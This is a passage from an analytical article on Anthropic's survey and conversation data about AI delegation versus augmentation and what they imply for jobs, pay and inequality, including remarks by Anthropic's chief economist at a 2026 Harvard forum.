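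Overall, 57% of respondents said AI had made their skills more valuable, and respondents with a higher automation share were more likely to say so. 68% said they learned more with AI, but this hardly varied with how much people delegated. Anthropic points out that these are self-assessments and can't rule out a loss of skill. In the experiments described earlier, people who asked for answers often did worse on later tests, and the Othello players who had used a coach felt more successful than their scores justified.

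Enthusiasm about AI could explain the whole pattern, by leading people to delegate more and to expect a pay rise without either causing the other. Anthropic found that adjusting for how long people had used Claude made little difference, and treats this as some evidence against that explanation because early adopters are probably more enthusiastic. But length of use is a weak measure of enthusiasm, since a new user may be thrilled with Claude and a long-standing user may have it only because of work.

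People's positions at work may matter too. A business owner who has Claude write the company's advertisements keeps the money saved, while an employee who does the same may only get more advertisements to write. If owners and senior staff delegate more, they could be right to feel optimistic, but we couldn't use their optimism to predict what will happen to everyone else.

Anthropic's measure of optimism separates people who expected a positive effect from everyone else, so it groups those who expected no change with those who expected harm. Heavy delegators could therefore be more likely than others to expect a pay rise and also more likely to expect a pay cut, if fewer of them expected no change.

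The sample is far from typical of workers. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and few were women. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but people chose whether to answer, and the analysis leaves out infrequent users. It would probably also miss anyone who lost a job and stopped using Claude.

Respondents were less optimistic about junior colleagues than about themselves. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. This partly fits the payroll data, in which young workers have fared worst, but those data show fewer people being hired, not more people losing jobs. The survey could easily miss that kind of harm because it asked about people who already had jobs.

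### Does delegation reduce the demand for workers?

Delegation could plausibly reduce jobs more than augmentation does. If a company can hand over a whole task without anyone guiding the work, it no longer needs a person for that task, whereas augmentative use still requires someone in every conversation. Beginners would be especially at risk, because employers often give them well-specified tasks that are easy to check. The pattern in the payroll data is what we would expect if this were happening.

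But delegation and augmentation can have the same effect on employment if they save the same amount of labour. Suppose a firm has ten bookkeepers who each work 40 hours a week, 400 in total. They spend 100 of those hours entering transactions. If they delegate this to a chatbot and spend 20 hours checking the results, the firm needs only 320 hours of work, which eight people can do. Now suppose they delegate nothing, but the chatbot's explanations and checks cut the time each task takes by 20%. The firm again needs 320 hours and eight people.

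Whether two bookkeepers lose their jobs depends on how much more work the firm can find:

workers needed = 320 hours × growth in work ÷ 40 hours

If the firm lowers its prices and gets 25% more work, it still needs ten people. If it gets more work than that, it needs to hire. The automation share contains no information about the firm's customers, so we can't use it to predict which of these will happen.

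Pay depends on which tasks the chatbot takes over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an argument by David Autor and Neil Thompson that removing the easier tasks from a job can raise its pay while reducing the number of people in it, because the remaining work requires more expertise. Removing the expert tasks can lower pay. A bookkeeper who delegates data entry might therefore earn more, while one who delegates the search for errors might earn less, even though both conversations are directive. Demirer and colleagues add that a worker who only checks the final result of a chain of tasks may need less skill, so a company could hire someone at lower pay. Their model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

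The effect on jobs and pay also depends on why people delegate. Anthropic offered two explanations for the rise in directive conversations in 2025, either of which would raise the automation share. If better models were completing more tasks, the people who do those tasks for a living faced a greater risk of losing work. If users were learning how to work with AI, the most adaptable workers might see more demand and higher wages.

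Conversations with Claude matched to the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those matched to the worst-paid third, and Claude also wrote more per turn. Anthropic finds this encouraging and suggests that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. That may be true for the person in the conversation, but a marketing manager who spends an hour refining a campaign with Claude may be doing work that a junior employee used to do.

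At a Harvard forum in September 2026, the economist Jason Furman asked Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, whether a model that replaced Furman's research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it would be both, because it would augment Furman's work and displace the assistant (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026). The transcripts would show only Furman's use of the model, so they would count as augmentation if he discussed every result with Claude.

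The mode of use may still help predict which occupations will hire fewer young people, and the association in the payroll data is strong enough to take seriously. But the mode of use doesn't reliably predict what happens to the person delegating or how many workers a firm will need.

### Steering AI towards augmentation

At the same forum, McCrory said his team wants to find out whether Anthropic can "operationalize directed technical change", but that he doesn't know whether it's possible. Directed technical change is the idea that people can steer innovation, in this case towards technology that complements workers instead of displacing them.

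McCrory thinks AI has so far mostly complemented skilled workers, and noted that Claude hasn't automated every task in any occupation. But an employer can cut jobs long before AI does every task in them. He also expects AI to widen inequality, because the people adopting it tend to be better paid. Augmentation could add to that inequality if it mainly makes well-paid people more productive.

The Harvard Crimson reports that McCrory wants his team to help Anthropic weigh public benefits against commercial interests, and that he said the company shouldn't make these choices alone. Its article on the forum doesn't describe how Anthropic would change Claude or judge whether the change had worked. Anthropic could raise the augmentation share, a convenient measure, without protecting any jobs. If Claude asked Furman more questions before each analysis, more of his conversations would count as task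 iteration, but he still wouldn't need the human assistant.
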